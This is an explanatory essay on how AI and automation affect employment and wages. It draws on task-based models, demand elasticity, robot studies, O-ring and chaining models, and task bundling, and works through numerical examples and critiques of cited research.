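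Work can also disappear when a technology helps workers without automating anything. *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI* (Karthik Tadepalli, November 2026) gives the example of fertiliser, which makes a field yield more but takes over none of the farmer's tasks. People eat only a little more when food gets cheaper, so farms need fewer workers to feed them. Suppose fertiliser raises the crop from each hour of work by 10 per cent, the price falls to match, and the elasticity of demand is 0.2. People then buy about 2 per cent more food, and farm work falls by about 7 per cent.

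### When the Jevons paradox applies

People who expect growing demand to preserve jobs usually cite the Jevons paradox, often too loosely. Applied to jobs, the paradox holds only if a lower price raises sales enough to increase the total amount of human work.

More output is therefore not enough to keep people employed. If AI halves the time a lawyer needs for a contract and clients have 50 per cent more contracts reviewed, the law firm needs a quarter less of its lawyers' time. For the paradox to apply, the extra sales also have to come from the lower price. Cotton in the nineteenth century is a good example, although rising incomes and population also increased sales. Cotton no longer fitted the paradox in the late twentieth century, when consumption barely grew and jobs disappeared. Oks calls the cash machine "a classic case", which seems too strong given what deregulation contributed.

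Even where the label fits one period, it may not fit the next. Albert Wenger, an investor who writes the blog Continuations, points out that Jevons's own forecasts of coal demand were wrong because he did not foresee oil and gas. Coal lost customers to a substitute, much as bank branches did.

### Could demand grow tenfold?

Wenger's main objection to applying the paradox to AI is that it requires sales to grow so much. If 90 per cent of the work is automated, as in Amodei's example, sales have to grow tenfold to keep employment constant, and Wenger thinks that for many products this is "clearly not going to happen". At 95 per cent, sales have to grow 20-fold, and at 99 per cent, 100-fold.

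A reader commented on the post that tenfold growth is plausible in many industries, such as law. The reader claimed that more than 99 per cent of complaints settle or never reach litigation because of the cost, so cheaper lawyers could mean 100 times as much legal work.

There is clearly unmet demand for legal help, but the 99 per cent figure has no source and is weaker evidence than it seems. Lawyers have already worked on most cases that settle, and the two sides often settle because neither wants to risk losing. A hundred times as many trials would also need far more judges. Advice, contracts and small disputes seem more likely to grow quickly, because they don't have to wait for a court. Bessen mentions that as software for searching legal documents boomed, jobs increased for paralegals, who used to do much of that searching. This supports the optimists' view when automation is modest,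 but it doesn't show that the software caused the hiring.

If machines do nine tenths of the work at a quarter of the human cost, the price falls by about two thirds. Demand must then grow tenfold to keep employment level, which requires an elasticity of just over 2. If human work makes up only 60 per cent of the original price, the required elasticity rises to about 4.4. Demand for cars in 1910 would have been elastic enough to meet either requirement at first. But elasticity has to average that much over the whole fall in price, and in the industries Bessen studied, it declined as prices fell.

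Noah Smith predicts in Noahpinion's *Will AI take away the coding jobs?* that AI tools will lead to more coders because demand for software will grow. He compares AI tools to industrial-era machine tools. Demand seems more likely to keep growing for software than for food, since there is no obvious limit on how many programs the world can use, although somebody still has to want each one enough to pay for it.

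Demand for medicine is harder to judge. People in poor health would like more of it, but insured patients often don't see the price, so a lower cost may not change how much they ask for. If insurers or governments agreed to pay, more frequent check-ups and monitoring could absorb a lot of cheaper medical work. Bessen thinks demand for health and financial services may still be elastic, and doesn't expect that to change much in the next 10 or 20 years if AI is used much as earlier software was. After that, he warns, lower costs could saturate these markets, and they could start losing jobs as the cotton industry did. Faster progress adds jobs faster while demand is elastic, but it also makes demand stop responding to lower prices sooner.

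Demand has grown tenfold before, as it did for cotton. But that growth happened over most of a century, while the population was growing fast, and AI could automate 90 per cent of some kinds of work much faster. Even if demand eventually caught up, many people could be out of work in the meantime.

### Can a technology be pro-worker in itself?

If demand matters this much, it is hard to tell from a tool's design whether it will be good for workers. Some economists still want governments to encourage worker-friendly AI. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) make the leading proposal in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do.

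Acemoglu and his co-authors imagine three tools for aircraft mechanics. The first tells an untrained person which screw to turn, so airlines no longer need to pay for a mechanic's training, and pay falls even if they hire more people. The second helps trained mechanics diagnose difficult faults, which improves their work but also lets beginners compete with veterans. The third trains mechanics to service spacecraft. Almost nobody does that work yet, so this is the only tool of the three without an obvious loser.

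The proposal extends this to five types of technology. A faster cable stripper for an electrician, or an improved version of one already in use, could raise or lower pay, because prices may fall as output grows. A robot that installs the cable is not pro-worker. Tools that let less expert people do an expert's work help some workers and hurt others. Only technologies that create new tasks are "unambiguously pro-worker". Fibre-optic cable, for example, gave electricians new work to learn and charge for. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 worked in occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940.

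They also argue that AI will often work better as a collaborator than as a replacement. An AI adviser can be useful despite making mistakes because an expert can catch them, whereas a machine that works alone has to be almost flawless. In their view, firms and AI developers underinvest in collaborative tools, partly because they expect more profit from automation and partly because the field is committed to building machines that surpass people. The case for collaboration weakens as AI becomes more reliable.

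Tadepalli argues that no technology is inherently pro-worker, because whether it makes workers more valuable depends on the economy around it. He says the smartphone meets the proposal's definition of pro-worker, since it gave many workers new abilities and didn't imitate tellers, yet it put tellers out of work. One of the proposal's real examples is a search tool that helps US patent examiners find earlier inventions. The proposal concedes that the benefit to examiners depends on whether the patent office uses the time saved to hire fewer of them.

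In *WTF is pro-worker AI*, Gans finds a contradiction in the definition of "pro-worker." Expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, and a tool that gives more people the same ability makes it less scarce. Teaching everyone to read eliminated the extra pay that literate people used to earn, but nobody calls universal education anti-worker.

Tadepalli is right that nobody can certify a tool as good for workers in advance. Even a technology that creates new tasks for one group can take customers from another, so "unambiguously" is too strong. But design still matters. If two tools lower the price of a survey by the same amount, the one that leaves surveyors more to do on each survey will keep more of them employed, whatever the elasticity of demand.

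The disagreement matters for policy. The proposal's nine policy directions include research grants and prizes for pro-worker tools, which would require officials to guess how whole markets will respond. Tadepalli thinks the measures that change employers' incentives are more coherent, though he would call them redistribution. For instance, taxing hiring and software purchases equally doesn't require anyone to predict which tools will help.

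## Does the gain survive in the economy as a whole?

When the survey firms cut jobs, the surveyors who left had no effect on anyone else's pay, which is a fair simplification for one small occupation. But if machines take over tasks in many occupations at once, the people who lose work all look for it in the jobs that remain. The extra competition lowers pay there, even for people whose own tasks no machine can do.

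But the money that house buyers save on surveys also creates work elsewhere. Restrepo therefore thinks demand elasticities get too much attention in discussions of the whole economy. These elasticities determine which industries gain workers and which lose them. Whether workers as a group benefit depends on how much automation adds to total output and how easily displaced people can move into other work.

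### Acemoglu and Restrepo's task model

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) models the whole economy as a bundle of tasks, much as Gans models a single job. Total pay equals total output multiplied by the labour share, the fraction of income that goes to workers.

The displacement effect of automation lowers the labour share, because the income from an automated task goes to the machine's owner. The productivity effect raises total output, so total pay can rise or fall.

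Technology also creates tasks that people do better than machines, such as designing databases or maintaining robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the resulting rise in demand for labour the reinstatement effect. In their model, new tasks always raise total pay, because they increase both output and labour's share of it.

As horse-drawn reapers and harvesters spread across American farms between about 1850 and 1870, labour's share of farm income fell from 33 to 17 per cent. Demand for labour across the economy still grew. Production moved from farming into industry, where workers received a larger share of income. That share rose from 47 per cent in 1850 to 55 per cent by 1890 as factories created new kinds of work.

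Acemoglu and Restrepo also estimated how much each effect changed total American pay per head of population after the Second World War.

| Contribution to yearly growth in pay per head | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity effect | +2.4% | +1.54% |
| Displacement effect | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| Reinstatement effect | +0.47% | +0.35% |
| Actual growth, including smaller factors | +2.5% | +1.33% |

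New tasks made up for nearly all the displacement in the earlier period and half of it in the later one, when productivity also grew more slowly.

Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred displacement and reinstatement rather than observing them directly. They looked for movements in each industry's labour share that changes in wages and machine costs could not explain, and counted unexplained falls as displacement and unexplained rises as reinstatement. If firms in an industry gained market power and kept more of their revenue as profit, the labour share would also fall, and this method would count the fall as automation.

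### When does the average wage rise?

For a fixed workforce, the model gives a short equation for the average wage:

ln w = (1/σ)[ln Y + ln(1 − s) − ln L]

Here w is the wage after inflation, Y is total output, L is the amount of work people do, s is the share of all tasks that machines do, and ln is the natural logarithm. This version treats all workers as alike, and it is easiest to follow when σ is 1, because each task then earns a fixed share of income. People do 1 − s of the tasks, so they earn 1 − s of the output, and dividing that by L gives the wage. At other values of σ, the percentage changes in the brackets are multiplied by 1/σ, so a σ of 0.5 doubles their effect on the wage.

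A small change in the logarithm of a quantity is roughly its percentage change, so a further step of automation raises the average wage only if output grows by a larger percentage than the human share of tasks shrinks. As in the survey market, this condition becomes harder to meet as machines take over more of the work.

Keeping L fixed means everyone who loses a job finds another one, perhaps at lower pay, so the equation can't show even temporary unemployment.

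### So-so automation

"So-so" automation, which displaces people but saves little, is the clearest case in which output grows too slowly. Suppose σ is 1, the economy's stock of machines is fixed, and people do half of all tasks. If machines take over one more percentage point of tasks, the human share falls by 2 per cent, from 50 to 49 per cent, and firms have to spread the same machines over more tasks.

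If a machine costs 90 per cent as much as a person for the same work, output rises by only 0.1 per cent and the average wage falls by 1.9 per cent. If it costs 10 per cent as much, output rises by 2.3 per cent and the wage by 0.3 per cent. In this example, the average wage rises only if the machine costs less than about 13 to 14 per cent as much as a person.

This depends heavily on the stock of machines being fixed. If firms can get as many machines as they like at the old price, the wage rises by 0.2 per cent with the expensive machine and 4.6 per cent with the cheap one. *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) explains why the average wage can't fall under those conditions. Competition keeps the price of the final product equal to its cost, and the price of machines doesn't change, so the saving can only go to wages. The result also requires constant returns to scale, which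 means that doubling every input doubles output.

In practice, the supply of machines is probably tight at first and looser after some years, so a technology could lower the average wage for a while and raise it later. Even when machines are plentiful and the average wage rises, so-so automation can cut the pay of people who did the automated tasks and can't easily do other work. Restrepo finds that this happens only if the saving from automation is small and the displaced people have difficulty changing work. If they could move easily, they would share in the average gain, and if the saving were large enough, the productivity effect would outweigh their loss.

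Acemoglu and Restrepo give automated customer service as an example of so-so automation, since it replaced human staff but generally has a poor reputation. Whether a machine is so-so also depends on the local wage, because it saves more money where workers are scarce and expensive. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest this may be why automation seems to have helped workers more in Germany, Japan and South Korea, where the workforce is ageing quickly, than in the United States.

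Another problem is that firms automate more than is efficient when jobs pay above the market rate. Suppose a firm pays $50 an hour to someone who could earn and produce $40 an hour elsewhere. A machine that does the job for $45 saves the firm $5, but the economy spends $45 to free up work worth only $40, and the worker loses $10. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) argue that automation tends to target such jobs because they offer employers the largest savings. This makes wage losses larger than they would be in a competitive labour market.

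### What happened with industrial robots

The best-known test of the model is Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs* (2020). They compared 722 American commuting zones, areas within which most people live and work. A zone counted as heavily exposed if, before robots spread, many of its people worked in industries that later adopted them quickly. American firms might have bought robots because their industry was already in trouble, so Acemoglu and Restrepo predicted adoption from the spread of robots in European countries that were ahead of the United States in using them. They also checked that the exposed zones had not already been following different trends from other zones between 1970 and 1990.

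From 1990 to 2007, one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of an area's population in work by 0.39 percentage points and hourly wages by 0.77 per cent, compared with an area without the extra robots. That is about six jobs per robot, including jobs in shops and construction lost because local people had less to spend. When Acemoglu and Restrepo extended the period to 2014, the employment effect shrank to 0.25 percentage points and the wage effect grew to 1.13 per cent, perhaps because wages had taken longer to adjust.

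A comparison between places leaves out gains that reach every place, such as cheaper cars. To calculate the national effect, Acemoglu and Restrepo had to add assumptions, including that a robot cuts the cost of a task by about 30 per cent. They estimated that each additional robot per thousand workers lowers national employment by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 per cent, which are smaller losses than the local ones. The total loss is about 400,000 jobs. The local figures are more reliable because they depend less on the model.

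Later studies found that the American result doesn't apply everywhere. In Germany, according to research in Restrepo's review, each robot removed about two manufacturing jobs from a region, but total employment there did not fall. Young people who might once have taken factory jobs went into business services instead.

Pooling the research makes the effect look smaller still. *Robots and wages* (Jurkat, Klump and Schneider, 2025) combined 2,468 estimates from 55 papers and found an overall wage effect close to zero. It also found signs that researchers studying the United States selectively reported negative wage effects. *Robots vs. workers. Evidence from a meta-analysis* (Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic, 2025) found minimal overall effects on employment and wages, but harm in some settings, including the United States and manufacturing. The American losses were probably real but smaller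 than the published estimates suggest.

Robots may also have raised productivity only a little. Schneider (2025), in *Do robots boost productivity?*, pooled more than 1,800 estimates from 85 studies and concluded that robots had so far given productivity "at best, a small boost". Such a small effect would help explain why robots did so little to raise wages, even where they did no great harm.

### How moving between jobs spreads the losses

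Other workers bear part of the loss when automation displaces someone. When displaced workers apply for other work, pay falls for the people who already do it, some of whom then move in turn. *Tasks at work* traces these effects across 500 groups of American workers, defined by characteristics such as education, age and sex. A group whose tasks are automated bears about 45 per cent of the loss, and competition for work shifts the rest to other groups.

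Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that automation between 1980 and 2016 lowered the pay of people with only a high-school education by 4.3 per cent, raised the pay of college graduates by 17.6 per cent, and raised the average wage by 4.4 per cent. The loss for people with only a high-school education would have been 10.1 per cent if they had been unable to compete for other groups' tasks. These figures deserve some caution because the model, with all its forces included, predicts that average wages would grow by 23 per cent, but they grew by about 5 per cent.

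Moving is easier for people who have not yet started in an occupation. Restrepo cites research on American telephone operators between 1920 and 1940. When a city switched to mechanical exchanges, the number of young women working as operators fell at once by 50 to 80 per cent. Existing operators became 8 percentage points less likely to be in work, and those who found other jobs often earned less. Employment among young women who entered the workforce later did not fall.

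### Baumol's cost disease

Spending also moves towards work that machines have not made cheaper. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s. Suppose 50 people make furniture and 50 people look after the elderly, all for the same pay, and households always want the two in equal amounts. Machines that cost almost nothing then double what each furniture maker produces.

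Households want more care to go with the extra furniture, so about 17 furniture makers become carers. The remaining 33 make 67 units of furniture, and the 67 carers provide 67 units of care, compared with 50 of each before. Everyone's pay now buys a third more. Carers are no more productive than before, but employers must match furniture makers' pay to keep them. Care therefore becomes more expensive relative to furniture, and its share of household spending rises from half to two thirds.

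This is better for workers than the name suggests, because people whose work nobody has automated get a pay rise from automation elsewhere. But the gain is limited by the work that still needs people. Doubling productivity in half of this economy raises pay by only a third, and even if furniture became free, pay would at most double. The example also assumes that furniture makers can do care work as well as anyone else. *Tasks at work* finds a similar pattern in American health care and legal services, which had slow productivity growth and took up a growing share of the economy.

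High prices for human work also give firms a reason to automate it. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) model an economy in which doing a task produces data that machines can later learn from. When tasks are strong complements, the economy keeps doing many of the tasks that machines are bad at, so data about those tasks builds up and machines eventually take them over. Wages rise at first and then stagnate. When tasks can easily replace one another, some work stays human and wages keep growing. So complementarity, which raises the value of the remaining human tasks at any given moment, can lower wages in the long run. This result is theoretical and depends on machines being able to learn every task from enough data.

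### Can wages rise while the labour share falls?

Automation reduces the labour share, but wages can still rise if output grows enough. The American share fell from 67.8 per cent in 1987 to 58.4 per cent in 2019. People often treat such a fall as a sign that workers are losing, though it doesn't by itself show that they are. Ray and Mookherjee (2021) showed that capital accumulation alone can reduce the labour share while wages keep growing. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) derives separate conditions for a falling share and a falling wage: the share falls once AI can replace labour fairly easily, but the wage falls only once AI can replace it even more easily.

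Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, go further and argue that a lower labour share would raise average wages in all twelve rich countries they studied. Their proof starts from an identity:

wage = labour share × output per hour

With constant returns to scale, output per hour depends only on the technology, which their model indexes by the labour share, and on the amount of capital per hour of work. For a given amount of capital per hour, the wage is highest at some particular labour share. When the share is above that level, reducing it by 1 per cent raises output per hour by more than 1 per cent, so the wage rises. Below that level, the same reduction raises output per hour by less than 1 per cent, so the wage falls. This is the same test as in the wage equation when σ is 1.

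To find out which side of the peak each country is on, Autor and Kausik fitted a standard production function to data for the United States from 1954 to 2019, and to data starting in 1995 for Japan and ten European countries as a group. For the United States, they estimate that a 1 per cent fall in the labour share, for example from 60 to 59.4 per cent, raises the average wage by 2.4 per cent. The American share fell by about 0.1 per cent a year over the period, and they attribute 16 per cent of real wage growth to this fall. In the other countries the share rose slightly, which they estimate held wage growth back by about 6 per cent.

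The theorem is sound, but the estimates look too large. Output per hour has to rise by about 3.4 per cent for the wage to rise by 2.4 per cent while the labour share falls by 1 per cent. That is almost 6 per cent more output for each percentage point of income that moves from workers to capital. In the earlier example with a fixed stock of machines, a machine at a tenth of the human cost added only 2.3 per cent per point. To add nearly 6 per cent, new machines would have to cost well under 1 per cent as much as people doing the same work, whereas *Robots and Jobs* assumed a saving of only about 30 per cent.

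The size of the estimate comes largely from how the formula measures capital. It uses the logarithm of capital per hour of work, which depends on the unit. Counting the same capital in thousands of dollars instead of dollars lowers the logarithm by 6.9, enough to turn the American gain into a loss if the fitted coefficient stays the same. Refitting the equation might offset some of this, but a real economic effect shouldn't depend on the unit. The narrow margin of error that Autor and Kausik report doesn't account for this, because it reflects uncertainty about only one coefficient.

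They also hold total factor productivity fixed when the labour share changes. Total factor productivity is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain, and in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model it includes the savings from automation. Two technologies that reduce the labour share equally can therefore have very different effects on wages, depending on how much they save, and a formula based on the labour share alone doesn't capture that difference.

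Finally, the estimate assumes competitive markets. Autor and Kausik acknowledge that if the labour share fell because firms gained market power, wages would fall too, because no extra output would offset the loss. Researchers have blamed the fall in the American labour share partly on the growing dominance of large firms and on weaker unions. To the extent that they are right, the 16 per cent figure counts changes that lowered pay as a gain.

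## What happens inside a job when some of its tasks are automated?

Models of the whole economy usually treat tasks as separate. In these models, having a machine check the records for a house survey doesn't affect how well the surveyor inspects the roof. In practice, a surveyor with an extra hour may inspect the roof more carefully, but one who hasn't read the records may not know what to look for. Economists who have recently modeled such links within a job disagree about whether people get better or worse at their remaining tasks when machines take over the others.

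### Kremer's production function

Kremer's O-ring model, which Autor borrowed for his 2015 essay, multiplies the qualities of all the tasks that go into a product:

output = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Quality runs from 0, when a task fails completely, to 1, when someone does it perfectly. If a product takes ten tasks and each has a quality of 0.99, the product keeps 90 per cent of its full value. At 0.9 each, it keeps only 35 per cent.

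The formula quantifies Autor's point that an improvement in one task is worth more when the others are done well. Raising the quality of one task from 0.5 to 1 adds 0.46 to output if the other nine are at 0.99, but only 0.19 if they are at 0.9. If output were the sum of the qualities, the improvement would add the same amount in both cases.

### What people do with the time they save

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply this formula to a single worker who does several tasks and has a fixed number of hours to divide between them. The quality of each task is proportional to the time the worker spends on it. The firm can rent a machine that does a task at a fixed quality, q, and needs no supervision, so the worker can spend the freed time on the other tasks. The algebra appears in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay in Alex Imas's newsletter. If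 n tasks share h hours, an hour of work adds one unit of quality, and machines take over k of the tasks, then

output = q^k × [h / (n − k)]^(n − k)

Suppose a worker divides eight hours equally among four tasks, the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and output is the product of the four qualities. Output is then 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. If a machine takes over one task and does it at quality q, the worker can spend two hours and 40 minutes on each of the other three, and output becomes (8/3)³ × q, or about 19q. This exceeds 16 if q is above about 0.84, even though the worker did that task at a quality of 2. A machine less than half as good as the worker at a task can therefore raise output, because the worker does the other tasks better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

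The table continues the example with machines of quality 2, the same as the worker's original quality.

| Tasks automated | Hours for each remaining task | Output | Quality the next machine must exceed to raise output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 16 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 38 | 1.19 |
| 2 | 4 | 64 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 64 | 8 |
| 4 | none left | 16 | – |

The standard in the last column rises because the worker keeps getting better at the remaining tasks. A worker with a whole day for one task does it at a quality of 8, so replacing that worker with a machine of quality 2 cuts output from 64 to 16.

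### Bundled adoption and pay

A machine's value also depends on which other machines the firm has. In the table, the first machine adds 22 to output and the second adds 26. Suppose a unit of output sells for $1 and each machine rents for $23. One machine alone loses money, but two together add $48 and cost $46. A firm that considers its tasks one at a time would rent no machines, while a firm that considers them together would rent two. If machine quality improves gradually, the firm that considers its tasks together goes straight from no machines to two when q reaches about 1.97, so steady technical progress can change a workplace suddenly.

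The worker's pay can rise too. If firms compete for workers and the product's price stays the same, two machines of quality 2 raise pay from $16 a day to $18. Better machines raise the worker's value much more, because they multiply the value of the one remaining task. But they also make it easier for the firm to do without the worker, so Gans thinks the effect on wages becomes harder to predict once full automation is a credible threat. In this example, the most the firm would pay to keep the worker rises to $455 a day when machine quality is 6. It falls to $23 when quality reaches 8, because the firm could then rent a machine to do the last task for that amount.

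The size of these numbers comes from the formula, not from evidence about real jobs. Doubling the worker's hours doubles the quality of all four tasks, which multiplies output by 16, and few products become 16 times as valuable when people spend twice as long on them. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) multiplies a worker's two tasks together and takes the square root, so doubling the input to both only doubles output. The equivalent for four tasks is the fourth root. The last column of the table then stays the same, but two machines of quality 2 raise output by 41 per cent instead of quadrupling it. The first machine also adds more than the second, so the firm no longer has a reason to buy them together. It would have one only if the machines were considerably better.

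The focus mechanism also depends on how much extra time improves the work. If quality rises with the square root of the hours, a machine has to be 65 per cent as good as the person to break even, compared with 42 per cent in the original example. If extra time makes no difference, as with a form already filled in correctly, the machine has to be as good as the person. The worker must also be able to switch to the other tasks. *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026) points out that most models, including Gans and Goldfarb's, assume people can move their effort freely between tasks. A lawyer who is excellent at reviewing documents may be mediocre at strategy, however much time she has.

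A better product doesn't guarantee more jobs either. House buyers might prefer cheaper surveys to more careful ones. Firms would then use the freed time to do more surveys, and the number of surveyors would depend on demand, as described above.

### What exposure scores leave out

Public discussion of AI and jobs often starts from exposure scores, which estimate how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published the best-known estimates in 2023. They found that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80 per cent of American workers, and at least half of the tasks of about 19 per cent. They counted a task as directly exposed if AI could cut the time it takes by at least half. Many readers assumed that exposed jobs would disappear, though the researchers did not say so. People online also shared a ranking of occupations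 by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, as a forecast of job losses. It was a weekend project based on an AI model's quick estimate of how digital each job is.

Gans and Goldfarb argue that scores that add up tasks overstate displacement when the tasks are complements. In the four-task job, automating one task gives a score of 25 per cent, even though the worker still works eight hours and produces more than before. Autor similarly warns in his lecture slides *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that an exposure score alone is not enough to tell whether AI will replace people's expertise or support it.

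Imas's essay adds that a firm's incentive to automate depends on how many tasks the job has. Suppose it costs $10 million to automate one task. If people still have to do 19 others, the firm keeps paying its workers. If it was the only task left, the firm saves their entire pay, so it has a much stronger reason to invest. Imas is therefore more concerned about lorry drivers, whose job consists mostly of driving, than about management consultants, even though consultants have higher exposure scores. One reader concluded that consultants may be less safe than this suggests, because firms might leave a job with many tasks alone until only one or two still need a person, then automate those and eliminate the job almost at once.

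The number of tasks in a job depends partly on how they are defined, though. A reader of Gans's essay objected that how a firm organises its work determines where one task ends and the next begins. Driving could count as one task, or as three: steering, watching the road and planning a route. Counting three would make the driver's job look safer from automation without changing the risk, because a self-driving system would take over all three together.

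### Chains of AI steps

Gans and Goldfarb assume that machines need no supervision, which is often untrue of AI. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) include the time people spend checking AI's work. They treat production as a fixed sequence of necessary steps. A person can do a step by hand, or let AI do it and check the result. AI can also do several steps in a row while the person checks only the final result, an arrangement they call a chain. For example, AI might find the data, run the analysis and draft the report, while a data scientist checks only the report.

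If the check finds a mistake, AI starts the chain again. The expected human time is therefore the time for one check divided by the probability that AI gets every step right. The paper gives an example with three steps, in which the units of time can be read as minutes.

| Step | Time by hand | Time for one check | AI's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
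| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If each step is considered separately, the first two are quicker by hand and only the third is worth giving to AI, for a total of 35.4 minutes. If AI does all three in a chain, it succeeds about 26 per cent of the time, so the person has to check the final result about four times on average. But each check takes four minutes, so the total falls to 15.6 minutes.

AI takes over the second step, even though it usually gets that step wrong, because leaving it to a person would break the chain of automated steps. A score based on each step in isolation would therefore understate how much of the job AI takes over.

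The saving depends on the person noticing, from the final result alone, that an earlier step went wrong. This may be unrealistic for a data scientist, because an analysis of the wrong data can still produce a convincing report. The model also assumes that checking a long chain takes no longer than checking its last step. Demirer and colleagues say that chains would still save time if each extra step made the check a little longer, but a longer check doesn't solve the problem of mistakes it never finds.

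The order of the steps also matters. In another example, AI does two steps fairly well and two badly. If they alternate, the fastest option is to do everything by hand, which takes 28 minutes. If the two steps AI does better are next to each other, it can do both and a person only has to check the work once, which cuts the total to about 24 minutes. Both versions of the job have the same exposure score. An earlier version of the paper by Demirer and colleagues compares lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer can hand over the research, slides and examples in one block, whereas a tutor alternates between preparing material and diagnosing what a student has misunderstood.

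Chains can also make progress in AI look uneven. In a two-step example where AI quality ranges from 0 to 1, the firm uses no AI below 0.5. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, it uses AI only for the easier step, and each further improvement brings a smaller benefit. Above 0.92, it uses AI for both steps, and the time saved by further improvements jumps.

### When one task prepares people for the next

People may also get worse at their remaining tasks, because doing one task can teach them things they need for another. The economist Philip Trammell studies this in *Workflows and Automation*, where a workflow is a cluster of tasks linked in this way. Automating the first few tasks in a workflow has little or no effect on output, because people keep doing some of them by hand to stay good at the rest. Automating the remaining tasks has a larger effect, because it then makes sense to use the automation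 fully.

Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026) quotes Trammell's example of AI that writes code. Suppose a programmer normally spends half the day writing code and half debugging it. If AI does the writing but the programmer takes twice as long to debug the unfamiliar code, debugging takes all day and AI saves no time. If AI then does the debugging too, it saves the whole day. Trammell therefore expects automating the second half of a job to matter much more than automating the first. He cites research by Judy Shen and Alex Tamkin as finding much the same problem with AI-written code.

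Automating some of a person's tasks may make them worse at the rest, which challenges Amodei's claim that people become ten times as productive when AI does 90 per cent of their job. A lawyer who no longer reads the documents has more time for strategy but may know the case less well. The strategy improves only if the extra time helps more than the lost knowledge hurts, and that probably differs between jobs. Scheduling meetings teaches a manager little about negotiation, so automating it should not make the manager a worse negotiator.

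Links between different people's work can delay automation too. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) studies the American telephone company AT&T, where operators once made up more than half of the workforce. Mechanical call switching dates from the 1880s, but AT&T began to introduce it only in the late 1910s and then took decades to finish. Feigenbaum and Gross found that call switching was tied to nearly every other activity in the business, so the company couldn't replace the operators without changing other parts of the business.

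### Why firms may stop short of full automation

Even within a single task, it may be cheapest to leave some of the work to people. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems become predictably more accurate with more data, larger models and more training, but each gain in accuracy costs more than the last. At some point, improving the AI costs more than having people handle the difficult cases.

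Suppose a task costs a firm $100,000 a year in wages (the numbers are invented). An AI system that can do 90 per cent of the task costs $1,000 a year, and each time the share left to people is halved, the system costs ten times as much. At 90 per cent, the firm pays $1,000 for the system and $10,000 in wages, a total of $11,000. At 95 per cent, it pays $10,000 for the system and $5,000 in wages, a total of $15,000. The firm therefore stops at 90 per cent, even though it could automate more.

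Li and colleagues applied their model to 420 tasks that involve interpreting what someone sees, across 263 occupations. They surveyed 3,778 workers and other experts about how accurate the work must be. If each firm pays for its own system, automation is worthwhile for about 11 per cent of the wages paid for these tasks, and most of the savings come from partial automation. Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run, not just a stage towards full automation.

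Their own results on shared systems weaken that conclusion. If 1,000 firms share the cost of the system in the invented example, the cheapest choice is to automate almost 99 per cent of the task. People still have work to do, but it is worth only $1,250 a year to each firm instead of $10,000. Li and colleagues also find that sharing makes much more work worth automating, and that firms that adopt a system typically use it for most of the task. Many firms already buy access to the same few AI models, so the shared case seems closer to how they use AI now. The 11 per cent figure also covers only computer vision. Li and colleagues expect the same logic to apply to language models but did not measure their costs.

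### Can firms split the job?

When a machine can do some of the tasks in a job, the employer has to decide whether the remaining tasks still make a job for the same person. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) argues that this depends on how costly it is to separate the tasks. In a weak bundle, AI can take over some tasks and leave a narrower job, and employment in the occupation falls if demand is inelastic enough. In a strong bundle, one person has to do all the tasks, so AI can improve the work without replacing the person. The paper concludes that strong bundles protect both jobs and workers' share of the revenue.

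Princeton's notes on a talk about this theory list three things that can hold a job's bundle of tasks together: actions that need close coordination, knowledge from one task that helps with another, and results that can only be measured for the job as a whole. The notes give radiology as an example. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton warned that AI would displace radiologists, but radiology is now one of the best-paid medical specialties and is hiring at a record rate. Besides reading scans, radiologists talk to patients, consult surgeons and decide hard cases. This fits the theory, but growing demand for scans could also explain the hiring, so the example can't show how much the bundle protects radiologists' jobs.

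The main objection is that firms can change which tasks make up a job. Demirer and colleagues give the example of a professor who wipes the board after a lecture. The university pays a professor's wage for a chore that needs almost no skill, because finding and briefing someone else would cost more. AI could make jobs broader by making tasks easier, so that one person can cover more of them. It could also make jobs narrower if it can summarise unfinished work for the next person, because splitting a job would then be cheaper. The model doesn't predict which effect will be larger.

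A bundle that is strong today may therefore be weak in a few years. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, shows that AI could lead firms to redraw jobs without automating any tasks, by making it easier to pass on context. If AI reads a radiologist's scans, a hospital could have one person handle both consultation and supervising the AI, or split these tasks between two specialists. Gans also finds that a strong bundle can protect a senior job while the role of the less expert workers who used to do the automated task disappears. For example, a law firm might keep its partners but stop hiring assistants to search documents.

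Exposure scores can also mislead when automation changes which tasks each job includes. Gans shows that studies that ignore these changes can overestimate or underestimate AI's effect on pay.

### Which assumptions have researchers tested?

Demirer and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on chains. They combined exposure scores for about 18,000 tasks in more than 850 occupations with data on which tasks people give to Claude. The tasks people give to AI come one after another in a job more often than chance would produce. When similar tasks appear in different occupations, people are more likely to give them to AI in occupations where they also give it the neighbouring tasks. Among occupations with the same share of exposed tasks, people use AI for fewer tasks when the exposed ones are scattered.

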